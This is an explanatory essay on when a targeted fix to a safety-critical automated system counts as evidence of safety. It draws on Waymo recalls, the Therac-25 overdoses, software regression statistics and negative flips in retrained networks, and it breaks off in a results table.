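# When a Targeted Fix to an AI System Should Count as Evidence That It Is Safe

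## The question, and the terms it needs

When an automated system that controls a vehicle or a drug dose causes an incident, its maker usually changes the part that seems to be at fault and puts the system back into service. For example, a driverless car might enter a lane closed for roadworks. The maker studies the recording, decides that the software misread a row of cones, and changes the software. Engineers then recreate the event in a simulator and test the new version, which stops the car before the cones.

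The maker has shown at least that the new software behaves well in one reconstruction of one event. The maker, the regulator and the passengers usually want to draw two much broader conclusions, that the cars will now stay out of closed lanes and that it is reasonable to let them carry people again. Going from the replay to either conclusion is an inference, and how good it is depends on the system, the kind of change the maker made and which conclusion people draw.

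### Controllers and nonlinear effects

A controller is the part of a system that turns sensor readings into actions. In an automated insulin pump, it reads the patient's glucose level and sets the dose. In a driverless car, it is a chain of programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Perception software interprets the sensor data, prediction software estimates where other road users will go, planning software decides whether to cruise or stop, and control software steers and brakes along the planned path. The controller is the whole chain, although engineers use "control" only for the last program.

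Some links in the chain are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A programmer can read a hand-written rule that forbids the car from entering a closed lane. A neural network that recognises cones instead holds a great many numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs matched the examples. If the network misses cones at dusk, usually nobody can point to the few numbers responsible.

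Controllers of this sort are nonlinear, which here means that the effect of a change is not proportional to its size and differs from one situation to another. A simple lane-keeping rule, by contrast, sets the steering angle to a fixed multiple of the car's distance from the lane centre. Raising the multiple by 5 per cent increases every steering command by 5 per cent, so an engineer who checks the change at one distance knows its effect on the command at every distance. A nonlinear rule might apply the brakes when the perception software's confidence that a lane is closed exceeds 0.5. If the maker lowers that threshold to 0.4, nothing changes in a scene that scores 0.2 or 0.9, but in a scene that scores 0.45, the car used to drive on and now brakes hard. Whether that makes the car safer depends on whether the lane was really closed and whether another vehicle was following close behind.

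The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), where he explained his resignation that year from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme. Traditional engineering, he argued, relies on the mathematics of continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. In software, a small change can have a large effect. Littlewood and Strigini applied this to testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress has grown too large, so a tester cannot increase the stress gradually and watch for early signs of failure.

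Parnas was writing about changes in a program's inputs, but the effects of changing the program itself can be just as hard to predict. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described a case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers use this form to report a safety defect and its correction (the recall remedy) to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a changed method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The cars already had features that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Those features had not changed, but with the new predictions as input they made some cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

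### Four kinds of fix

A targeted fix is a change meant to remove what the maker believes caused an incident, while leaving the rest of the system as it was. The edit can be small. Chen and colleagues assembled 1,331 bug fixes from Apollo and Autoware that each altered a single file. The kind of edit matters more than its size, because it determines what remains to be proved.

The maker can add a hand-written rule or guard, such as one that slows the car whenever it may be among roadworks. Other engineers can read a guard and often list the conditions under which it acts. But a guard acts only when its trigger is detected, so one that responds to cones does nothing when the perception software misses them.

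Changing a parameter or a priority means altering a number or a ranking that the software already uses, such as the braking threshold above. Waymo's fix for the school buses was largely a change of this kind. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. Such an edit may take only one line, but it affects every situation in which the software uses that number or ranking, including ones nobody considered.

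When a learned component has misread a scene, the maker's natural response is to add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the component. Retraining is the hardest of these changes to call targeted, because it can adjust any of the component's numbers and so change how it responds to scenes unrelated to the incident.

A maker can also leave the behaviour alone and narrow the operating domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, patients, speeds) in which the system may work. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it began the same day to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes, while it worked on a final remedy. The restriction made its cars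 less likely to encounter flooded roads, provided the weather data and maps were right, but no better at judging them.

Real remedies often combine different kinds of fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, the company's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a changed priority and a rule to slow down. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways four months later.

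### Three claims that people run together

"The problem is fixed" can mean that this incident will not recur. That is the narrowest claim, and a faithful replay of the incident provides most of the evidence needed to support it. It is also the least useful claim, because the same combination of cones, light and traffic will rarely occur again.

It can mean that this class of incident is now rare enough. Someone then has to define the class (does it include a lane closed with barrels, or by a police officer's raised hand?) and count. The unit for counting is the demand, which is one occasion on which the system has to act correctly. In the example, each closed lane that a car meets is a demand. If a fleet meets 10,000 closed lanes a month and wrongly enters one in every 1,000, it makes ten incursions a month. Yet a version with that failure rate would pass a single randomly chosen demand 999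 times out of 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini recommend counting failures per demand for a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, and failures over time for a system that is always in control of something dangerous. Both measures suit a driverless car, because it meets closed lanes one at a time but steers continuously.

Or it can mean that the system as a whole is acceptably safe, which is what a regulator has to decide before letting it back on the road. The usual way to support that claim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses as its top-level claim that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout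 its entire operational life". It leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" to be settled elsewhere, because that depends on ethics, law and how people perceive risk.

Let *c* be the rate of serious harm from the blamed cause and *r* the rate from everything else, so the old version does harm at the rate *c* + *r*. After the fix, the rates are *c′* and *r′*. The system is acceptably safe if *c′* + *r′* ≤ *T*, where *T* is the highest rate that society will tolerate. The replay provides one observation relevant to *c′* but none relevant to *r′*. If the blamed cause was responsible for one in ten harmful events, a perfect repair would still leave the other nine.

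### The five premises

A maker that wants to use the fix to show that the whole system is safe has to argue roughly that thorough testing had shown the system to be safe, the incident exposed one flaw, and that flaw is gone, so the system is at least as safe as everyone had thought. This argument works only if five premises hold.

1. *Diagnosis.* The maker knows the cause of the incident. This is less simple than it sounds, because incidents tend to need several conditions at once. When a Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, the company listed four in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024): the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Waymo updated both the map and the software's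 response to poles.

2. *Removal.* The change removes the cause wherever it acts, and not only in the reported case. Chen and colleagues found that certain categories of bug in Apollo and Autoware kept coming back and were harder to exterminate than the rest.

3. *No new harm.* Nothing else got materially worse. Engineers call behaviour that was correct before a change and is wrong after it a regression. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that most models of software reliability either assume perfect fixes or average out the setbacks, although there is no upper limit to the unreliability that a bad fix can add.

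4. *Carry-over.* Evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. This differs from the absence of new harm: a new version may happen to be better everywhere, and its maker may still have no right to quote the old version's mileage on its behalf. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a strict line, under which tests support a reliability claim only for the version that underwent them, and judges that reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably infeasible. A more lenient approach starts from a stated degree of belief that the new situation is no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much earlier driving then counts when a vehicle moves to a new operating domain, but leaves software updates to future work.

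5. *Sufficiency.* The incident did not show that the earlier evidence was too weak. A crash tells engineers something about their tests as well as about the car. After the pole crash a blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), asked how software that gave utility poles a low damage score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Without a good answer, one has to suspect that other flaws slipped through by the same route, and a repair to the handling of poles does nothing about those.

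In the notation above, diagnosis and removal bring *c′* close to zero, and the absence of new harm keeps *r′* from rising much above *r*. Carry-over lets the maker use old test results as evidence about *r′*, and sufficiency means that those results were strong enough to show that *r′* is small. If a premise is false, the car may still be safe, since a fix can work by luck after a wrong diagnosis, but the reason for believing that it is safe is gone. The kind of fix determines which premise is most doubtful. Narrowing the operating domain leaves most of the old evidence valid, because the software still behaves as it did. Retraining casts doubt on both carry-over and the absence of new harm.

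### What can support them

Re-simulation means running the changed system on a reconstruction of the incident to see what it would now do. It supports removal for that one case, and also supports diagnosis if the old version fails in the same reconstruction.

Coverage measures how much of a defined set (code, situations, combinations of conditions) the tests have exercised. Wide coverage supports the claims that a fix removed the flaw across a whole class of incidents and introduced no new harm. A gap in coverage may explain how the flaw got through, which bears on whether the fix is sufficient.

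Monitoring after release can test removal, the absence of new harm and sufficiency under real conditions, but the results come only once the public is using the system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats such field data as necessary to keep a vehicle's safety argument valid over its life. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure arise from it.

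Re-certification is a fresh approval, by a regulator or independent assessor, of the changed part or the whole system. It produces no test results of its own, but it has a second party judge all five premises, carry-over in particular. The assessor's main tool for judging carry-over is a change impact analysis, a documented study of everything a change could affect, which determines what the maker must test again. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that changes to perception, scheduling, control logic or model capabilities may all invalidate earlier safety assumptions, so the list of things to retest can be long. For medical devices, the regulator can do some of this judging before anything has gone wrong, by approving a predetermined change control plan that sets out which later changes the maker may make and how it must test each one.

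## Whether the fix removed the cause or only the reported case

When a maker announces that it has removed the cause of an incident, "cause" may mean the trigger, the fault or the process cause. The trigger is the circumstances that made the system misbehave, such as a row of cones on a bend at dusk. The fault is the defect that turned those circumstances into a harmful action, such as a neural network's failure to detect cones in low light. The process cause is the flaw in how the maker specified, built or tested the system that let the fault through, such as a test programme with no roadworks at dusk.

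Waymo listed four conditions for the 2024 pole crash. The two that described the scene were triggers, and the two about the map and the damage score were faults. The blogger who asked how the damage score had got through testing was asking about the process cause.

How much a fix is worth depends on how deep a cause it addresses. If the maker marks one closed lane on the cars' map, it has dealt with the trigger, and the cars will avoid that lane. If it repairs the network, the cars should cope with any closure at dusk. If it adds roadworks at dusk to its tests, it may also find unreported faults. The cars would pass a replay of the original incident after either of the first two changes, so an engineer who sees only the replay cannot tell which one the maker made.

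Removing the cause is also hard because several different faults can produce the same accident, and a maker that finds one of them has no obvious sign that there are others.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from public documents. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated them, so outsiders know only part of how AECL developed and checked the software.

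The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, and if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, it hit the patient at nearly full strength. Three microswitches signaled the turntable's position to the computer. An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left more of that protection to software on the Therac-25.

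In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five times during one session while its display indicated that the patient had received no dose. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated the dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads; a normal single treatment is around 200. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected that a microswitch had failed briefly, so they wired switch errors into a machine by hand and found that one wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. AECL then changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch and told hospitals that this reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it conceded that it could only suspect the cause.

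*The Therac-25 Incidents*, an online account of the case, guesses that AECL got the figure of 100,000 by taking the chance that a microswitch fails, typically about 1 in 100,000, and combining it with the other safeguards. One failed switch could give the computer false information in the old design, but two had to fail together in the new one. If each switch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing and switches fail independently, the need for a second failure makes such an error 100,000 times less likely.

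That calculation covers only the switches. In the notation of the previous section, AECL had divided *c*, the rate of harm from the blamed cause, by 100,000 and left *r*, the rate from everything else, unchanged. If the two rates were equal to begin with, the machine became about twice as safe. Even a perfect repair of the switches could have made the whole machine 100,000 times safer only if the switches had caused at least 99.999 per cent of the original hazard. AECL was not sure that they had caused even one overdose. *The Therac-25 Incidents* criticizes such analyses more generally for tending to assume independence and to leave out whatever is hard to quantify, which in this case was the software.

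The first contrary evidence came within months. The Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September 1985. In December, according to Leveson and Turner, a woman treated there developed a striped reddening of the skin on her hip. AECL replied that its machine could not have caused the injury, citing the 100,000-fold improvement as part of its evidence, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. The company was using the fix to dismiss a new report of the harm that the fix was supposed to prevent.

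In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received a massive overdose. AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the failure, the hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator then kept trying until they could produce the fault at will. The operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to the code for electrons. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, part of the program did not register the change. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept the strength meant for X-rays.

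AECL's immediate response was to have hospitals remove the cap of the up-arrow key, which operators used to go back and correct entries, and tape over the contacts. This made the trigger, a fatal sequence of keystrokes, hard to type but left the fault in the program.

Then, in January 1987, the machine in Yakima overdosed another patient through a different fault. During treatment setup, the program repeatedly ran a test routine, adding one to a counter on each pass, and it skipped checking the equipment's position whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start a full-strength beam with the turntable out of place. The machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Hamilton so closely that Leveson and Turner thought software had probably caused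 the Hamilton overdose too, and it is quite possible that no microswitch failed there.

Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing one bug after another does not make a system safe, because nearly all complex software can misbehave under some conditions. They put more weight on AECL's poor software engineering and its decision to rely on software for safety without an independent check. Neither the new switch logic nor the missing key cap addressed these process causes. They also warned that the Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents involved coding errors, while most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought of. Errors in the requirements are harder to find by reading the program, because the program does what its designers asked.

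In February 1987, after discussions with the FDA and users, AECL announced a change that did not depend on a correct diagnosis. A hardware circuit would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. A maker that is unsure of the cause has good reason to prefer such a fix, if the protection really is independent. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive.

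### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

AECL probably blamed the wrong part. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is less clear-cut and perhaps more typical. The company gave a plausible diagnosis and made several sensible changes, but the hazard came back.

The first incidents happened in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into scheduled roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In its later recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures and a better response to them. The report gives no end date for the restriction and does not specify whether it applied outside Phoenix.

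On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a neighbouring lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who remembered the car "freaking out" as it approached where several lanes merged.

In the Bay Area the cars drove through cones, whereas in Phoenix they had missed signs for planned closures. A company can deal with planned closures partly by telling its cars about them beforehand. The April measures may have worked quite well against the kind of mistake that prompted them and still not have stopped the cars from driving through cones.

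Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating protocols in the first version of the report, which reached NHTSA on 17 June.

The amended version of 2 July was more specific. Besides the better recognition of roadworks, the changed priority and the rule to slow down, Waymo listed a better response to emergency vehicles near roadworks, new ways to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them, and more help from remote staff for any car that entered one anyway. The list included measures against both triggers and faults, and a way to limit the harm if those measures failed. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June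 and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning, so passengers probably regained freeway rides gradually.

Waymo's published count of incursions into closed freeway lanes started rising again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had made another software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its recall report, which is quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars that entered a coned-off closure on 9 November did so three days after that update.

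News accounts differ on what happened on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed a separate fix that day, for cars that respond wrongly to police officers directing traffic by hand. Both accounts can be right, since a company may put two changes into one release or finish them on the same day. But the update for closed lanes, unlike the one for police signals, was not a finished remedy.

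Two days after the last incursions, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered both deployment and driverless testing, though it became public only on 17 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. The department considered the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

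The order will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained human specialists was to continue.

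On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, but had no final remedy to report. Rivers wrote on 30 November that the company was still working on one and that the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. As of early December, there was no news that the state had lifted its order.

### The same cause, or another one?

The public documents do not establish that the June remedy failed to remove the cause. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank in both versions of the June report. In the description of the defect, the company wrote that the cars might enter roadworks because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. The first fault is a bad choice between two dangers, as when a car avoids a truck by entering a lane it recognises as closed. It calls for a different repair from a failure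 to recognise the closure. From Waymo's wording, an outsider cannot tell which fault led each of the seven cars through the cones.

Wilkins quotes the November problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That sounds like the recognition half of the June description, but it fits several explanations equally well. Waymo may have corrected the priority but not the perception. The remedy may have worked on the cone layouts the engineers had studied and failed on new ones. A later software release may have undone part of it. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, so some of the later events may have involved a system that the June recall did not include. Nobody outside the company can choose between these explanations without the recordings and the software history.

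The update of 6 November is just as hard to judge. "Reduce exposure" suggests that it routed cars so they met fewer closures, without changing how they behaved at one. If so, the three cars of 9 November show that the update did not keep cars away from every closure, but they are little evidence of whether the driving software had improved.

This uncertainty hardly matters when judging a claim about how the cars behave. Suppose Waymo had claimed in July that its cars would now stay out of closed freeway lanes. The claim would have been false whether the old fault survived or a different one led to the same result, because it was about closed lanes and not a particular defect. The DMV could restrict the cars without knowing which had happened.

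The difference affects what to do next. If the original fault survived, Waymo should re-examine its diagnosis or its repair. A new fault with the same effect points towards the process cause, because Waymo's tests would then have missed at least two separate faults that make its cars drive into roadworks. NHTSA faces a similar question about Waymo's school-bus fix. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

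### What Waymo can say in its defence

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the 13 spring events, and Waymo reported none from the 11 in the autumn. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company pulled its cars back from freeways after each series of incidents, and a spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the November recalls standard steps in validating and refining the technology.

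The remedy may also have reduced the hazard a good deal without ending it. The counts of thirteen events before and eleven after can't settle this, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes the cars met. If, for example, the fleet met 1,000 closed lanes in April and May, thirteen incursions would be a failure rate of 1.3 per cent. If it then met 10,000 in October and early November, eleven incursions would be 0.11 per cent, and the remedy would have cut the rate about twelvefold. If it met 1,000 again, the rate would have fallen only to 1.1 per cent. The counts are also uncertain, since Waymo referred in its June report to "these and other events" without listing the others, and three cars entering the same closure count as three separate events.

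The absence of collisions offers only limited reassurance. If one incursion in ten ended in a collision, a run of 24 without one would still happen about 8 per cent of the time, assuming the events were independent, which they were not. The low crash rate is relevant to the broad claim that the system as a whole is acceptably safe, and may well be a strong argument for it. But it is little evidence of whether the June remedy removed the problem it targeted, because cars that enter closed lanes without hitting anything do not raise the crash rate, however often they do it.

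The fair criticism of Waymo is that it had no diagnosis, at least in public, precise enough for anyone to predict which failures the June remedy would prevent. That is narrower than the headlines suggest, because the remedy may have been a worthwhile improvement, and resuming service with it may have been defensible.

### Testing a diagnosis

The most direct way to test a diagnosis is to switch the supposed cause on and off, without changing anything else, and see whether the failure comes and goes with it. AECL did half of this after Hamilton. Its engineers wired in switch errors and proved that such an error could make the machine malfunction, but not that one had done so at Hamilton. Hager's experiment in Tyler was much better, because it showed that the fault appeared when the operator made the correction quickly but not when the operator worked slowly.

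Engineers could test Waymo's "and/or" in the same way. They could take the software of 18 May and make one version that changes only the priority and another that changes only the recognition of roadworks, then run each on the recordings from the seven cars. The results would show which change made a difference for each car. Releasing both changes together is a sensible way to protect the public, but if the cars then behave better, nobody will know which change helped, or which one to repair if the problem returns.

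This test requires a failure that engineers can reproduce, and some faults are intermittent. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first Tyler overdose because they did not type fast enough. Their inability to reproduce it was weak evidence that the machine was sound, and the hospital should not have had to rely on it. The test is more promising for failures at closed lanes. When three cars with much the same software drive into the same closure, something in the scene is probably causing the failure reliably, rather than a passing electrical glitch.

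A sound diagnosis also predicts failures that nobody has reported yet. If Waymo's cars entered closed lanes because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, the incursions should cluster where traffic merges or brakes nearby, and a car alone on the road should stay out. The passenger's memory of merging lanes fits this. But if the cars could not recognise the closure, the incursions should depend on the spacing of the cones, the light and the signs, and happen on empty roads too. A maker with a large fleet can write down such predictions before it designs the fix, then search its recordings for cases that contradict them. The microswitch diagnosis implied that modified machines would not overdose anyone in this way. The injury in Yakima contradicted it about three months after the modification, but AECL kept the diagnosis and denied that its machine had caused the injury.

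Near misses are also worth checking, because a fault that causes a few accidents usually causes many more events that end harmlessly. Leveson and Turner give the example of Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago that used the older Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses blew as often as three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data triggered the same software fault as on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's hardware protection cut in each time, so the fault blew fuses but harmed no patients. The editing fault explained both the blown fuses and the Tyler overdoses, neither of which a faulty microswitch would have explained.

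When a driverless car brakes hard just short of the cones, or remote staff have to guide it away from a closure, a safeguard has caught the error, but its cause may remain. If the June diagnosis was right and the remedy worked, these events should have become less frequent per closure after 29 June. Waymo could check this in its own records.

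## How a local change can alter behaviour elsewhere, and how to confine it

A maker can find the true cause of an incident, remove it everywhere, and still return a more dangerous system to service, because the change may have broken something that used to work. The third premise, no new harm, rules this out. It is awkward to test because the incident gives engineers a good idea of where to look for the old fault, but not for a new one.

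### How often fixes to ordinary software go wrong

Fixes to hand-written software provide a baseline. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied fixes that developers had made after release to several large operating systems, including Linux and a mature commercial system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The share was 39 per cent for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous events (the Therac-25's editing fault was one). Unfamiliarity with the code contributed to the errors, as developers who had never touched the files made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. Some incorrect fixes only fail to fix the old bug, so the share that created new ones is probably lower.

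FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that software failures accounted for 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Of those 242, 192 (79 per cent) came from defects that makers had introduced by changing the software after its first release. These changes included new features as well as fixes. The figure doesn't show how often a change led to a recall, because the FDA started from the recalls and gave no count of the changes that caused no trouble. If makers had made 19,200 changes, for example, one in a hundred would have led to a recall.

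A newer count also covers changes of every kind. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, traced 97,347 changes made to the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 11,910 of them, or 12.2 per cent, had introduced new bugs. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs are never found or never traced to the change that caused them. Firefox's developers review and test changes before accepting them, but some bugs still get through. In one case, a developer restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page, and afterwards the search box shifted whenever a search returned no results. Someone testing the scrollbar would have had little reason to try such a search.

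Fixing a regression can cause another one. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe chains of such regressions in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, and *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) cites a finding that Linux bugs in these chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

Most of these bugs hurt nobody, and makers of safety-critical systems hopefully test harder than browser developers do. But even a modest chance of a faulty fix matters if the new fault could be much worse than the old one. Suppose a fix would end one dangerous event a month but has a 12 per cent chance of introducing a fault that causes ten a month. On average, it would remove one event a month and add 1.2, so the maker should not release it until further testing lowers that chance.

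### Why a learned component is hard to change in one place

When a programmer adds a guard that brakes harder for cones at dusk, it has no effect at noon. A learned component uses the same numbers to produce its output in every scene, so changing them to fix its behaviour at dusk can also change its behaviour at noon.

A simple example has two inputs and two weights. The component multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, written *w·x*. The output is how hard the car brakes. The first input is how strongly a shape resembles a cone, and the second is how dark it is, with zero for an overcast afternoon. The car meets a cone at dusk, so *x* = (1, 0.5), and it brakes too weakly by 0.5. The smallest change to the weights that corrects this adds 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

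On a slightly brighter afternoon, the second input is −0.2. If a shape looks just as much like a cone, the output rises by 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The maker meant to change the car's behaviour at dusk, but got 72 per cent of the same change in daylight. The extra braking may be welcome if the cone is closing a lane, but if somebody has left it on the verge, the car brakes for no reason, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

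In general, raising the output by *d* at *x* with the smallest possible change also changes the output at any other input *z* by *d*(*x·z*)/(*x·x*). The output at *z* stays the same only where *x·z* = 0, as at (1, −2) in this example.

The maker could insist that the output for the afternoon scene, at (1, −0.2), stay exactly as it was. Only one change to the weights then meets both demands, adding about 0.14 to the first weight and 0.71 to the second. But in bright sun, at (1, −1), the car now brakes 0.57 less for a cone than before the fix, whereas the smallest change would have made it brake 0.2 more. Protecting the afternoon scene has created a dangerous fault in bright sun, and because the two demands determine both weights, the maker has no freedom left to protect another scene. A real network has far more weights and can satisfy far more demands at once, but any scene left out of those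 demands is still unprotected.

The engineer in this example can calculate every side effect with one formula, but neural networks stack many such sums and pass each result through a nonlinear step, which commonly replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an edit raises one of these sums by 0.36. If the sum was 0.2, the output of the step rises by the full 0.36. If it was −0.3, the output rises from zero to 0.06, and if it was −0.5, the output stays at zero. Later layers then magnify or cancel the difference. The same edit may therefore affect the network's output differently for two scenes that look alike to a person, and engineers usually have to run the network to find out.

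The vehicle adds feedback, since each action changes what the sensors pick up next. For example, suppose a lane-keeping controller corrects half of the car's offset from the lane centre at every step, and an update makes it steer 1 cm too far left each time. The car settles 2 cm left of centre. If the controller corrects only a tenth of the offset, the same error puts the car 10 cm to the left. Checking the new steering commands one at a time against a recorded drive would reveal the 1 cm error in both cases, but not how far from the centre the car would settle.

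### Regressions after retraining

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted negative flips in networks that classify photographs. When they replaced one network with a larger one, the error rate fell from 30.24 to 25.85 per cent, yet 4.89 per cent of the test images were negative flips. Since the error rate still fell by 4.39 points, the new network must have corrected the old one's mistakes on 9.28 per cent of the images, or about two for every new mistake it made.

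Flips occur even when nothing of substance changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of images, but the two differed on 10.4 per cent. Flips also occurred when the new version's training started from the old version's weights, which is closer to what a maker does after an incident.

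AI systems are often retrained because they met something they had no category for. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, comparing an old network trained to recognise 500 categories of object with a larger new one trained to recognise 1,000. The error rate on the original 500 fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but 6.14 per cent of the test images became negative flips, which the old network had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. When the new network was no larger than the old, the error rate on the original categories rose to 28.40 per cent. Ricci and colleagues explain that new categories crowd the old ones, so the right answer wins by a smaller margin and a slight shift can overturn it.

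If engineers knew in advance which cases would flip, they could retest only those. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to be ones on which the networks were uncertain, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that predicts which cases will get worse after an update. For now, engineers have to rerun the cases that the old version handled well, including those it handled with confidence.

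Traffic, unlike a photograph, reacts to what a network does. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two learned driving planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenarios, one group after another. They then ran the old and new versions through the same 56 simulated scenarios for 20 seconds each. A car passed if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the correct direction and made some progress.

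They compared several ways of updating the planners. Full retraining could change every weight. Adapter training changes only small added modules and leaves the original weights frozen. Replay mixes in stored examples from groups already learned. Projection applies the *x·z* = 0 condition from the two-weight example by removing from each update the part that would affect inputs like those of earlier groups.

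| Planner | Method of updating | Passed before | Of these, failed after | Newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Full retraining | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Adapters | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Adapters with replay | 32 | 9 | 5 |
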